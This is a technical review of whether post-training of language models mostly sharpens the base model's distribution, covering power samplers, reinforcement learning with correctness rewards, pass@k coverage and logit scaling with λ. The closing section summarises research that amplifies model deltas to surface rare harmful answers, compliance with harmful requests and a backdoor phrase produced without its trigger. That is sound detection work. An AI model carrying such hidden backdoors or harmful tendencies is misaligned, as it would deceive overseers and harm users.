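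In practice, the token with the largest ratio may be a word fragment whose ratio is mostly error, as in the earlier example with four tokens. Liu and colleagues got run-together words at λ = 10. These are evidence against pure sharpening, because a base model at a very low temperature picks its most likely tokens, which are rarely fragments, but they are not evidence of a preference for fragments. The same caution applies to the other three tests. A delta made of random numbers would reverse some ranks, disturb some odds and raise the entropy in some contexts, so an effect that doesn't match a temperature change shows only that R is not zero.

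### Why there is no single figure for the amount of sharpening

The natural method for estimating how much of a delta is sharpening (70%, for instance) is to plot the tuned log-probabilities against the base log-probabilities, fit a straight line and read 1 + c off the slope. If the delta is pure sharpening, all the points lie on the line and every way of fitting it gives the same c. Otherwise, c depends on how much weight each token has in the fit.

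For the tilt towards B, the sign of the fitted c depends on how the tokens are weighted, even though the tuned model is the same. With equal weight on the three tokens, c is +0.09, which looks like slight sharpening. With each token weighted by its base probability, c is −0.32, which looks like considerable flattening. Only B gained, so c is positive when B's base log-probability is above the average and negative when it is below. C pulls the average below B when the weights are equal, but weighting by base probability moves the average above B, towards A. The sign of the base-weighted c also gives the direction in which entropy first moves as λ increases from zero. Here c is negative, so the entropy in the table rises at first.

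Researchers choose different weights. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) fit the line over the base model's 200 most likely tokens, weight them by base probability and report the median slope across contexts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning in two ways. One centres the log-probabilities by subtracting their unweighted average over the available actions in each state, then fits a line and reports its slope and R², the share of the variation that the line explains. The other finds the power of the earlier model's distribution that is closest to the later model in KL divergence, and treats the remaining divergence as the part that sharpening does not explain. A high slope with a low R² would mean that likely actions tended to gain probability, but that the changes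 did not closely follow the straight line a temperature change would produce.

The slope also depends on which text supplies the contexts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce sharpened answers. Its median slope was 1.21 on the untrained model's text and 2.02 on its own answers. A control model trained by ordinary distillation gave nearly the same slope on both kinds of text, 1.11 and 1.14. They had expected the first model's slopes to differ, since its training signal came only from answers it had written itself. Measuring the delta only on the base model's text would have missed most of the sharpening.

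The method stops working when the base model is almost certain of the next token, because the base log-probabilities then vary too little to fit a line to. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried it on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose entropy along the relevant answers was only about 0.1 nats. They got slopes between 1.11 and 1.25 for every trained model and could not tell the models apart. The same estimator was accurate to four decimal places on artificial logits with a known exponent, so the problem comes from the low-entropy contexts. Such contexts are common in text by models that have already had a lot of fine-tuning.

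### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

So far, sharpening has meant changing the next-token probabilities. One can also sharpen complete answers by raising each answer's probability to a power α and renormalising once over all answers, which gives the power distribution. (This α is an exponent, not the extra amount of delta that Goodfire adds.) *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes sampling from this distribution to improve reasoning, and calls it a common misconception that a temperature of 1/α does the same thing.

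Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give an example in which each answer is two tokens long and each token is either a or b. The base model starts with a in 60% of answers. After a, it writes a again 90% of the time. After b, the two tokens are equally likely. With α = 2, the results are as follows.

| Distribution | aa | ab | ba | bb | Answers starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
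| Temperature 1/2 at each token | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power distribution | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At the first token, a temperature acts only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The power distribution also depends on what follows. The probability of b splits evenly between two continuations, so no single answer that starts with b is very likely, and squaring the two halves separately gives a smaller total than squaring the whole.

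The difference between token-level temperature and temperature on whole texts was known before the recent work on reasoning. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that for some distributions, no set of token temperatures reproduces a temperature on whole texts, even if the setting changes at each step. In its example, two tokens are equally likely. Any token temperature keeps them equal, but a temperature of 0.5 on whole texts changes their probabilities to 58% and 42%. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023), Shih, Sadigh and Ermon call the token-level method myopic and train models to approximate temperature on whole texts.

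Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap. For two candidate tokens a and b, the odds under the power distribution equal the odds under the token temperature multiplied by

exp((α − 1) × (H_b − H_a))

where H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of order α of the text that follows each token. Rényi entropy is a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to likely outcomes when α is above 1. In the table, H_a is 0.20 and H_b is 0.69, so the factor is 1.64, and it turns odds of 2.25 to 1 into 3.69 to 1. At the last token of an answer nothing follows and the two methods coincide, as *Scalable Power Sampling* points out.

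Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) proves that token temperature and the power distribution can give nearly disjoint distributions, even for answers of only two tokens. In its construction, an unlikely opening has a single completion and a likely opening has many. Suppose the likely opening is ten times as likely as the other and has 10,000 equally likely completions. With α = 2, token temperature chooses the unlikely opening 1% of the time, while the power distribution chooses it 99% of the time.

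This matters for the tests above because sharpening whole answers can look like a tilt when examined token by token. In an example from Karan and Du, one answer starts with *a* and two start with *b*, and the answer starting with *a* is 1.6 times as likely as either of the others. The base model therefore starts with *a* 44% of the time. A token temperature of 1/2 lowers this to 39%, while the power distribution with α = 2 raises it to 56%. If fine-tuning had produced that power distribution, the tuned model would favour *a* as the first token, whereas the base model favours *b*. In a comparison with token temperatures, this reversal would look like a new preference for *a*, although training had only strengthened the base model's own ranking of whole answers.

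In the split, R at each token is the log of the factor that depends on the text to come. It is a real residual relative to the next-token probabilities, but it comes entirely from the base model. The changing scores in Zhu, Zhang and Wang's experiment could have the same explanation, because they rule out pure sharpening of individual tokens but not of whole answers.

A result from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggests that the distinction can matter in practice. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 1/4 left its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, unchanged at 47.1%. Training it towards the power distribution of its own answers raised the score to 51.5%. Someone who tested only temperature would have concluded that this model had nothing left to gain from sharpening.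 The evidence is modest, though, as the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.9 to 7.9 points. When both versions ran at the lower temperature, the gain shrank to 2.75 points, with an interval that included zero. The training also kept the model close to a token-level target, so the result was not a pure power distribution.

Applying the same tests to complete answers avoids this problem. Sampling from the power distribution takes a lot of computation, but a test for sharpening only requires scoring finished answers, which takes one pass through each model per answer. An experimenter can collect many answers to one prompt, add up each answer's token log-probabilities under the base and tuned models, and plot the tuned totals against the base totals. If the delta is pure sharpening of whole answers, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1 + c, the answers keep their order, and the odds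 between any two are raised to the power 1 + c. Ordinary low-temperature decoding can't replace this test. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that methods that adjust one token at a time generally do not reach the most probable complete answers.

For this test, the experimenter should score the tuned model itself, not text generated at larger values of λ, because the usual decoder applies λ at each token and so only approximates the exact family. If the tuned model in the two-token table were exactly the power distribution with α = 2, the exact family at λ = 2 would be the power distribution with α = 3, and 9.2% of answers would start with b, compared with 9.9% under the per-token rule. The error is small here, but it can build up in longer answers.

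Sharpening whole answers can also imitate a preference for short ones. Every uncertain token lowers an answer's total probability, so raising these totals to a power tends to favour short answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a similar effect in their sampler, which weights partly written candidates by their probability so far. Candidates that had stopped early gained weight relative to those still being written, and in one check this made the weighted average length 25.9 tokens shorter than the unweighted average, before they added a correction. If answers became steadily shorter as λ rose, the curve could look like a growing drive towards brevity even though the delta contained only the base model's own probabilities.

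## How much of what post-training adds is sharpening

Most of the evidence on real models comes from an indirect comparison. Researchers improve a base model's performance as much as they can without using information about which answers are right, then measure how much of the gain from training this reproduces. If the scores match, sharpening could account for what training added.

Papers on this subject often use "sharpening" for any concentration of probability on answers that the base model already produces. This sense is broader than raising the base distribution to a power. Training with a reward for correct answers also concentrates probability on some of those answers, but it favors them because they are correct, not because they are likely.

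### Preference training and typical text

Preference training may sharpen a model if the reward model favours fluent text. It could learn to do so from annotators who like text that reads as familiar, a tendency called typicality bias. If familiar text is also likely under the base model, the learned reward contains a multiple of the base log-probability:

r(y) = g(y) + b × log base(y)

Here g(y) is everything else the annotators value in answer y, and b is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution for KL-regularised fine-tuning gives

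π*(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + b/β) × exp(g(y)/β)

The optimum is the base distribution raised to a power above 1, multiplied by a genuine preference term. If g is zero and b is 1, the optimum reduces to the power distribution that Tomihari and Sato derive.

A weak bias can have a large effect because training divides it by β. Suppose b is 0.05 and two answers are equally good, but one is 10 nats more likely under the base model. In the usual model of annotators, the probability of choosing an answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward, so annotators would pick the likelier answer only 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent on the base model is 1.5, and the odds of the likelier answer over the other rise about 150-fold, from e¹⁰ to e¹⁵.

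To estimate b, an experimenter could collect pairs of similar length and quality, such as two correct solutions to the same problem, and measure how often annotators choose the likelier one. The derivation gives a reason to expect some sharpening from preference training, but b alone would not give the share of sharpening in a particular model, which also depends on β and on how close training came to the optimum.

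### Getting a base model to reason without training it

There are more measurements for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Karan and Du compared sampling from the power distribution with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. They trained each model with GRPO on the MATH dataset's training problems and used α = 4 for the power distribution.

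They approximated that distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings procedure. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4, then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. Whether it keeps the new version depends on each version's probability under the base model, raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, this used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

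The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, which the GRPO training did not cover.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
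| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone reproduced more than half of the gain from training for the two Qwen models, and the power sampler came within four points of GRPO. The Phi results are weaker evidence about sharpening, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming, so it was easy to outperform.

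Sharpening can raise accuracy only if the likelier answers tend to be right. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain depends on the covariance between correctness and the base model's log-probability, as the identity for scaled deltas suggests. If the right answer to a question has a probability of 40% and two wrong ones have 30% each, sharpening with α = 4 raises the right answer to 61%. If the right answer has 20% and the wrong ones have 50% and 30%, the same sharpening lowers it to 2%. Matching GRPO's score by sharpening therefore shows that the base model's likelier solutions to these problems are often correct.

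Similar scores could also come from different distributions, so Karan and Du measured how likely each method's MATH500 answers were under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The power sampler's answers were more likely than the base model's own, and GRPO's were concentrated even more tightly at the top of the range. This fits sharpening, but rewarding correct answers would also move a model towards likely answers if correct answers tend to be likely.

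### What the power samplers are doing

A sampler's accuracy does not show whether it samples faithfully from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers do not reach this target. In their tests of the Metropolis–Hastings method, the likelihood term came to dominate the acceptance decision as α grew, so the sampler accepted more likely text and otherwise kept what it had. This makes the method more a search for likely answers than a way of drawing from a distribution.

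A second method, Power-SMC, keeps many partly written answers and periodically copies the ones with the most weight. With 64 candidates, nearly all the weight was on about eight of them within 64 tokens of each restart, and by the end the surviving answers descended from only six beginnings. Changing α had little effect on how likely the finished answers were. Karan and Du had also noticed that accuracy hardly changed for α above 2, and took it as a sign that the method was robust. Talwar and colleagues instead explain the small effect of α by the sampler's failure to do what α specifies.

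They then tried best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps one. They sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 1/4 and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In another version, they kept the four most likely partial answers after every 64 tokens and duplicated them. The MATH500 scores were as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
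| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best of 16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16, with duplication | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |

Best-of-N with duplication came within about one point of Power-SMC on all three models. But best-of-N is a much weaker form of sharpening than the power distribution. Choosing one of 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, whereas the power distribution has no such limit. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 10 nats under the base model, setting α = 4 increases the difference to 40 nats.

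This result is evidence against the power distribution as the explanation of the gains, but not against the broader idea that the base model already gave the better answers higher probability, because best-of-N used only the base model's log-probabilities and had no access to the solutions. The result also complicates the straight-line test for sharpening. A model trained to reproduce best-of-N answers would give more probability to likely answers without raising the base distribution to any single power, so its delta would follow a curve that flattens at the top.

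Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the true power distribution to test whether it is worth aiming for. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best scores of any method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA's science questions (ordinary sampling scored 35.9% on GPQA). On Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC at mathematics. The base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short, an extreme case of the bias towards brevity that comes with sharpening whole answers. Karan and Du's sampler, by contrast, slightly lengthened the average answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 600 tokens to 679, which further suggests that its output was still far from the power distribution.

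### Sharpening and task reward under one training method

A sampler and a trained model differ both in what the method aims for and in whether it updates the model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* removes the second difference by using the same reinforcement-learning procedure for both aims. One run rewards an answer for being correct, and another rewards it for being likely under the base model. Neither of these two runs has a KL penalty. The base models had already been instruction-tuned, so they may have had less sharpening left to gain.

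The table gives single-attempt accuracy. The last three tests, from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, are harder. The table shows both the best and the final checkpoint for training on likelihood.

| Model and test | Base | Power sampler | Likelihood reward, best | Likelihood reward, final | Correctness reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
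| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

Training on correctness was stable and gave better results in every comparison. Training on likelihood improved the model at first, but performance later collapsed even as the likelihood reward kept rising. The optimiser worked correctly, but the reward's optimum favours short answers. When the experimenters computed the reward over a fixed number of tokens, so that stopping early no longer increased it, Qwen2.5 3B's final score on MATH500 rose from 19.6% to 60.0%.

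The power sampler's poor results on the competition problems are weaker evidence against sharpening than they seem. At a power of 1, a correct sampler should reproduce the base model's score, but this one scored 4 to 12 points lower in all five rows. Sharpening still improved on the sampler's own score at a power of 1 everywhere, including by 5 points on AIME 2024.

A third kind of run in the same paper is a fairer test of sharpening. It trained the model towards the base distribution raised to a small power, with no reward for correctness. With a power of 1.25, the final Qwen3 4B scored 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT. It beat the base model on all three but scored below the model trained on correctness, though only by about a point on HMMT.

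### What a right-or-wrong reward should do

Accuracy can't show whether a delta consists of sharpening, because both a power and a reward can raise it. The probabilities of different correct answers are more informative. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what they should be if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned model is

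π*(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(1/β) if y is correct, and base(y) if it is wrong

Every correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between any two correct answers are the same as in the base model. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero, leaving the base model restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the closest distribution to the base model in KL divergence among those that give only correct answers.

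Suppose a problem has three correct solutions, with base probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and the model is wrong the other 90% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 90% requires 1/β ≈ 4.4. The three solutions then have probabilities of 54%, 27% and 9%, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Sharpening with α = 2 would change the ratio to 36 : 9 : 1.

In this ideal case, the delta takes only two values, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Scaling it by λ multiplies the base model's odds of answering correctly by exp(λ/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. The exponent on the base model stays at 1, so the change is all tilt and no sharpening. The trained model has gained a preference for correct answers that the base model lacked, although the base model could already produce each of them.

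Under the same formula, if the base model solves a problem with probability p, training multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(1/β). This raises the chance of success on every problem the base model can solve at all, so a tuned model at the optimum would do at least as well as the base model given the same number of attempts, however many that is. If it does worse, something other than the reward has affected it.

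### Coverage and the dispute about new abilities

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k measures coverage, meaning how many problems a model can solve at all. Much of the present dispute began when Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare trained models with their base models. According to Tomihari and Sato's summary, reinforcement learning often improved accuracy for small k, but the trained models could fall behind their base models for large k. This suggested that training had made the model's existing solutions more reliable without teaching it anything new.

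That evidence came mainly from mathematics and programming. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agentic tasks, in which a model calls tools over several turns. The study compared 14 base models from four families with their released post-trained versions on three benchmarks, giving each model up to 128 attempts per task. The differences reflect demonstrations and preference training as well as reinforcement learning, and the developers haven't fully disclosed their training methods.

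Post-training Gemma 4 31B increased both the share of tasks it always solved and the share it always failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Over 128 attempts per task, the share solved every time rose from zero to 26%, while the share solved at least once fell from 87.6% to 56%. Among the Gemma 4 models, the number of attempts at which the base version overtook the post-trained one on WebShop fell from over 128 for the smallest model to about 3 for the largest.

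Sharpening would produce this kind of movement, because it makes a model nearly always solve the tasks it usually solves and nearly always fail the ones it usually fails. An ideal correctness reward would not, since it should make no solvable task harder. The comparison is imperfect because the base models needed a special prompt and a more forgiving interface for their tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models ran without these aids, which had lowered their performance. There is also no reason to think that the developers trained them on WebShop's own reward.

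The sharpening tax of the title measures how much less a tuned model gains from further attempts than its base model does. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive without any loss of coverage. If a base model had a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt and the tuned model had a 50% chance, both would solve practically every task within 128 attempts, but the tax would be about 0.14 because the tuned model needs fewer retries.

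A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and tested it on the same games. On Sokoban, PPO training raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. On FrozenLake, pass@1 rose from 26.3% to 63.7%, and pass@128 fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. The benchmark for right-or-wrong rewards rules out such a drop in pass@128 at the optimum.

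They then changed only how the model generated its practice attempts, using a higher temperature on problems it kept failing and a lower one on easy problems. On Sokoban, pass@1 rose further to 61.1% and pass@128 recovered to 69.7%. Much of the lost coverage therefore came from how the training searched for answers rather than from the reward.

Other work reports that coverage can grow. Tomihari and Sato cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu group that derived the scaling rule), in which models given prolonged reinforcement learning outperformed base models even with many attempts. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* also reports that training on correctness raised Qwen3 4B's pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 21.1% to 32.2% on HMMT.

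It is doubtful that those gains reflect new abilities, because the run that trained towards a power of 1.25 reached 62.2% and 28.9% on the same two measures with no reward for correctness. Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, improved pass@k at large k, while stronger sharpening reduced it. Mild sharpening may help by reducing small errors, any of which can spoil a long solution. A change in coverage, whether up or down, is therefore not enough to tell whether training sharpened the model.

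A new ability is hard to define for a model that never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 1% chance of finding it in 128 attempts, so in most experiments it would appear unable to solve the problem. At the optimum for a correctness reward with β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the tuned model succeeds 69% of the time. This would look like a new ability, although training had only reweighted existing answers. Sharpening could have produced this result only if the rare solution was already one of the model's most likely complete answers.

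### Why training loses diversity anyway

Many training runs have no KL penalty, including the correctness runs in the comparison above. Dymetman points out that the reward then does not depend on diversity. A model that always writes the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that uses every correct answer, so the result depends on the path training takes. According to Tomihari and Sato's account of work by He and colleagues (2025), GRPO tends to reinforce the correct answers that were already likely, which would add some real sharpening even though the reward does not favor it.

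With a penalty, the ideal model is unique, but a network may be unable to represent it. Training then has to choose among the distributions that the network can produce. It prefers one to another when

gain in average reward > β × (increase in KL divergence from the base model)

If β is small, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of diversity. A network can easily memorise one correct answer, since it only has to make one token likely at each step. Spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions is harder, because the network has to coordinate its token probabilities at every branch. So the most accurate models that training can reach tend to give a narrow range of answers.

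Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The model being trained can see only the previous token, so it can't see the first token when it writes the third. Its easiest way to be correct is to repeat one token throughout.

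At 1/β = 5, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At 1/β = 10, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that training had nearly eliminated.

A model much closer to the filtered model was possible within the same limits, which Dymetman considers a fault of the training objective. But one of the closer alternatives was right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model, so the collapse had greatly improved accuracy. A large language model can also look back over its whole text, and it's uncertain how severe the problem is at that scale. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

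This kind of collapse differs from sharpening, though both make a model repetitive. The restricted model converged on the sequences it could produce reliably, whatever their rank in the base model. If a real delta contains such a collapse, scaling it with λ above 1 would strengthen the model's tendency to give an answer that neither the reward nor the base model had singled out.

### How large the share is

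One rough way to measure the share due to sharpening is to divide the gain from a method that uses only the base model's probabilities by the gain from training on correctness. These ratios can be calculated for single attempts from the published scores.

| Study | Model and test | Method without a correctness reward | Share of the trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Power sampler | 87% |
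| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Power sampler | 86% |
| *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | Power sampler | 87% |
| *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | Power sampler | 61% |
| *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* | Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | Training towards power 1.25 | 82% |
| *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | Training towards power 1.25 | 50% |
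| *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | Training towards power 1.25 | 15% |

The two papers' results on MATH500 are closer than their titles suggest. Both find that a Qwen model can reach nearly nine tenths of the trained gain without being told which answers are right. Their results differ more on harder problems, where the ratios are lower and vary widely. The competition sets are small and the gains on them are a few points, so the 15% figure could easily have been much higher or lower.

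These ratios compare scores and do not divide the delta into parts. They can exceed 100%, as when Qwen2.5 3B scored 69.2% on MATH500 with a search for the most likely answers and 66.9% after training on correctness. The ratios also depend on the starting score. Talwar and colleagues measured 39.0% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, while Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model with a higher limit on answer length.

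The coverage experiments show that many tuned models are narrower than a correctness reward requires, but they don't measure what percentage of post-training's effect is sharpening. Oh and colleagues attribute the narrowing to sharpening. Dymetman's mechanism is different but would cause the same loss of coverage, and pass@k cannot be used to distinguish the two.

Comparing correct answers to the same problem could show how much of what post-training adds is sharpening. An experimenter would apply the straight-line test for whole answers to the correct ones alone. If training had only rewarded correctness, their deltas would all be equal. If it had also sharpened the base model, the likelier answers would have larger deltas. If a few answers had gained far more than others that were equally likely before training, the model would have collapsed onto a few arbitrary answers. The same comparison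 would work for preference training if annotators rated the answers as equally good.

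## Measured curves when the logits of two models are combined

A dose-response curve requires generating text at many values of λ. Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic sweeps of this kind because they wanted an easier way to choose the penalty strength β, which normally means training a new model for each candidate value. The scaling rule can instead imitate a penalty of β/λ with two existing models. Liu and colleagues also retrained models at the matching strengths to test how good the imitation was.

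### Comparing scaled models with retrained ones

For the first comparison, Liu and colleagues wrote the reward by hand. A small T5 model that could already summarise news articles received a reward of 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length, with β = 0.1. The average reward rose steadily with λ, even though the rule had only two outcomes. Retrained models received comparable rewards and produced similar distributions of length. The summaries got worse as the length reward rose, and PaLM 2, a much larger model, preferred them to the base model's summaries less often. They point out that a model could satisfy the rule by copying the article and stopping somewhere between 40 and 50 tokens.

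The second comparison used a reward model trained on human judgements of Reddit summaries. The six values of λ ran from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Each scaled model summarised 1,000 posts, and PaLM 2 chose between its summaries and a rival's. Scaled and retrained models won about equally often, even above λ = 1. Some of the higher values also beat the original tuned model, which suggests that the original penalty was too strong. For a model trained by DPO, a stronger penalty (λ below 1) worked better. The tuned model at λ = 1 therefore has no special status on the curve.

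Two models can have equal win rates while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. A closer comparison is to take pairs of summaries that people have ranked and count how often each model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, mentioned earlier, scaled and retrained models diverged as λ grew.

The third task was to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding any. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.011 to 10 and published examples about cancelling student debt. At λ = 0.011, the text included points missing from the list, such as a claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, it kept to the listed arguments. At λ = 5, it broke down into copying and stray fragments. Copying fits this reward because a copied sentence contains no invented content. The published examples do not show how often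 each fault occurred.

The sweep for general chat used the two Zephyr models and covered λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. GPT-4 scored the answers to 160 MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10. The score was already near its peak at λ = 0.5 and hardly improved beyond λ = 1. A model retrained at the strength corresponding to λ = 0.5 scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original.

These results make λ a fair stand-in for training strength, at least for moderate values and coarse measures such as win rates. This helps anyone choosing β but adds little to the argument about drives. Combining logits and training at a different strength can lead to similar distributions, but we can't tell from either how the network produces them. The agreement also held for the length rule, and few people would say that the T5 model had acquired a drive to write 45-token summaries.

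### Building the control into one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang avoid loading two full models. They copy the first layer, initialize the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and train only the copy on preference data. They then run the text through the model twice, with and without the extra layer, and combine the two sets of logits using λ.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, where λ = 0 is the model before preference training. Arena-Hard uses difficult single-turn requests, and its score is a win rate against a fixed baseline model. MT-Bench scores each turn of a two-turn conversation separately.

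| λ | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

Amplifying the same delta kept improving first answers but damaged follow-up answers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the damage to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. In support, they trained the base model further on longer conversations, and the second-turn score then fell only from 7.48 at λ = 0.5 to 7.06 at λ = 2. When they instead changed λ mid-conversation, using 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score was 7.71, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2. The damage evidently came from amplifying the delta in the second turn, not from the amplified first answer.

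A comparison in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* makes the explanation from single-turn data look incomplete. When all the layers of Qwen2.5 7B were trained on the same preference data, combining the tuned model's logits with the base model's at λ = 2 raised the second-turn score from 7.80 to 8.28. In Llama 3.2 3B the contrast was reversed. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the fully trained version fell from 6.51 to 5.30, while the version with the extra layer fell only from 6.36 to 6.24. How a behaviour responds to λ can therefore depend on which parameters the training changed, even when the preference data is the same.

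For the third premise, a delta that improves first answers but harms second ones is weak evidence of a general drive to give good answers. The evidence is not decisive, because a model could pursue a goal more strongly and still be worse at achieving it.

A score can also rise because the answers get longer. AlpacaEval 2, another test that uses a model as judge, reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. For Llama 3.1 8B with the extra layer, the raw rate rose from 17.9% at λ = 1 to 21.1% at λ = 2, but the adjusted rate rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%, so the adjustment removed most of the gain.

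Zhu, Xie and colleagues used the same design to switch between long and short reasoning. They trained the extra layer on short solutions to mathematics problems, so that λ = 0 gave the original long reasoning and λ = 1 gave short reasoning. Most of the change in length happened around λ = 0.5. At negative values of λ, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned for longer than the original, and its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by nearly 4%. The training behind this delta had only taught the model to be brief, although the curve alone might suggest a drive to deliberate that grows stronger as λ falls below zero.

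### Amplifying rare behaviours

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed model diff amplification at Goodfire, which applies the same rule to behaviours that rarely appear at λ = 1. They report three case studies.

| Case | λ | Rate in the unamplified model | Rate after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
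| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoor phrase without its trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first study fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The resulting models were then asked what to do about a husband the user was fed up with, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it was especially useful when bad advice was a small part of the data. Two other unrelated prompts gave similar results.

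Adding only 0.3 of the delta can have such a large effect because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and small changes to each one compound. In a 50-token answer, making each token 12% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 300.

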